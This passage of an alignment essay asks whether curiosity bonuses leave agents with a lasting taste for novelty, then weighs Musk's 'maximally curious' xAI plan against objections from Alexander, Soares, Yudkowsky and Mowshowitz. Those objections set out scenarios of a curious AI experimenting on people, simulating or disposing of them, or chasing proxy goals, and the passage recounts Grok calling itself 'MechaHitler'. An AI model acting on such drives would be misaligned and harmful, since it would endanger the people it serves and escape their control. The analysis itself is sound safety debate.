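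Learning that exploration is useful doesn't remove an agent's taste for it. The agent could value novelty both for itself and for its usefulness, just as people who take up a hobby for their health may also come to enjoy it. This is a problem for the proposal, which assumes that instrumental exploration replaces whatever the agent valued before.

The assumption that removing the curiosity bonus also removes what it taught the agent is nearly true of a planner that calculates the bonus for each imagined future. But a trained policy's learned values may last until further training penalises them. Anyone who switches off the bonus should therefore also train the agent in environments where exploring wastes time.

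Developers face a trade-off in deciding when to switch off the bonus. If Turner is right that agents first learn to respond to simple features, switching it off early would leave mainly habits and an interest in things like doors. Keeping it on through hundreds of varied environments would give a more general taste for novelty time to develop. To choose between these outcomes, developers could run the window test at several points before the switch and again after further training. If the agent still preferred unseen corridors in places where they had never been useful, its taste for novelty would have survived.

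A language model may explore to complete its task from the start, so developers may be able to skip the early stage of training with a curiosity bonus. But if the model picked up an interest in novelty from its training text, switching off a bonus wouldn't remove it.

### The dispute over a "maximally curious" AI

Elon Musk hopes for an AI that is always curious. In July 2023 he presented his AI company, xAI, which would compete with OpenAI and seek to "understand the universe" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He argued that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

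Musk still held this view in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want to spread intelligence. It would also want to see where humanity goes. He said that wiping out humanity would provide material for only a few more robots and would destroy everything the AI could have learned by watching people. He admitted he couldn't be sure that Grok, xAI's model, would stick to this mission, and he doubted that humans could control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

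Musk's argument depends on an AI that values novelty, or something close to it, and keeps valuing it as it becomes more powerful. It doesn't include a way to build one. When Patel asked what would make Grok truth-seeking, Musk talked about sound reasoning, testing inventions against the laws of physics, and tools for tracing errors inside the network. Nothing he described is a curiosity bonus, so evidence about curiosity-trained agents applies to his plan only by analogy.

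In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander made two objections to xAI's plan. One was that even a curious AI would not be safe. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer, to compare the two. It might find it easier to scan people and study simulations. Or it might learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on to something else.

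The worry that the AI would move on from people assumes that it values lifelong novelty. If it valued only novelty within the current episode, people would become interesting to it again at the start of each one. It would then not lose interest in them permanently, but it could still experiment on them.

Soares, who accepts the premise for the sake of argument, says in a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare humans with. Musk compares them with rocks, while Patel asked whether they are as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are different goals. If an AI wants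 to know where humanity will go, the easiest way to find out could be to stop it from going anywhere.

Musk's best reply is that an AI with the resources of many star systems would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone, and that identical robots would be a poor substitute for the information lost if humans were gone. This gives the AI a reason to keep some humans as a sample, but not to keep billions of them or let them live as they like.

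Alexander also objects that we couldn't make an AI maximally curious even if we wanted to. He expects that it would instead learn to value something like a correlate of novelty. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious, and it goes on to uncover lost cities and explore distant moons. It may have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may be drawn to complexity in a sense that makes random noise more interesting than people, which is the noisy television problem on a larger scale. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to try being curious and then tell it to stop.

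Yudkowsky and Soares criticise Musk's plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it robustly care about truth. They assume that the AI would instead learn to value correlates of truth, form habits or acquire some other goal. They add that an AI that did care about truth above all would be lethal, because free and healthy humans are an inefficient way to produce truth. Here they assume, as Musk does, that the training worked.

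Some writers cite Grok as evidence that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that an instruction can have effects its writers didn't want. It is weak evidence about curiosity, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions rather than rewarded it for finding anything new.

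Musk's argument is even less reassuring if the AI explores only as a means to another goal, because it would lose interest in people once they had nothing useful left to teach it. If the AI has only exploratory habits, it makes no difference how interesting people are.
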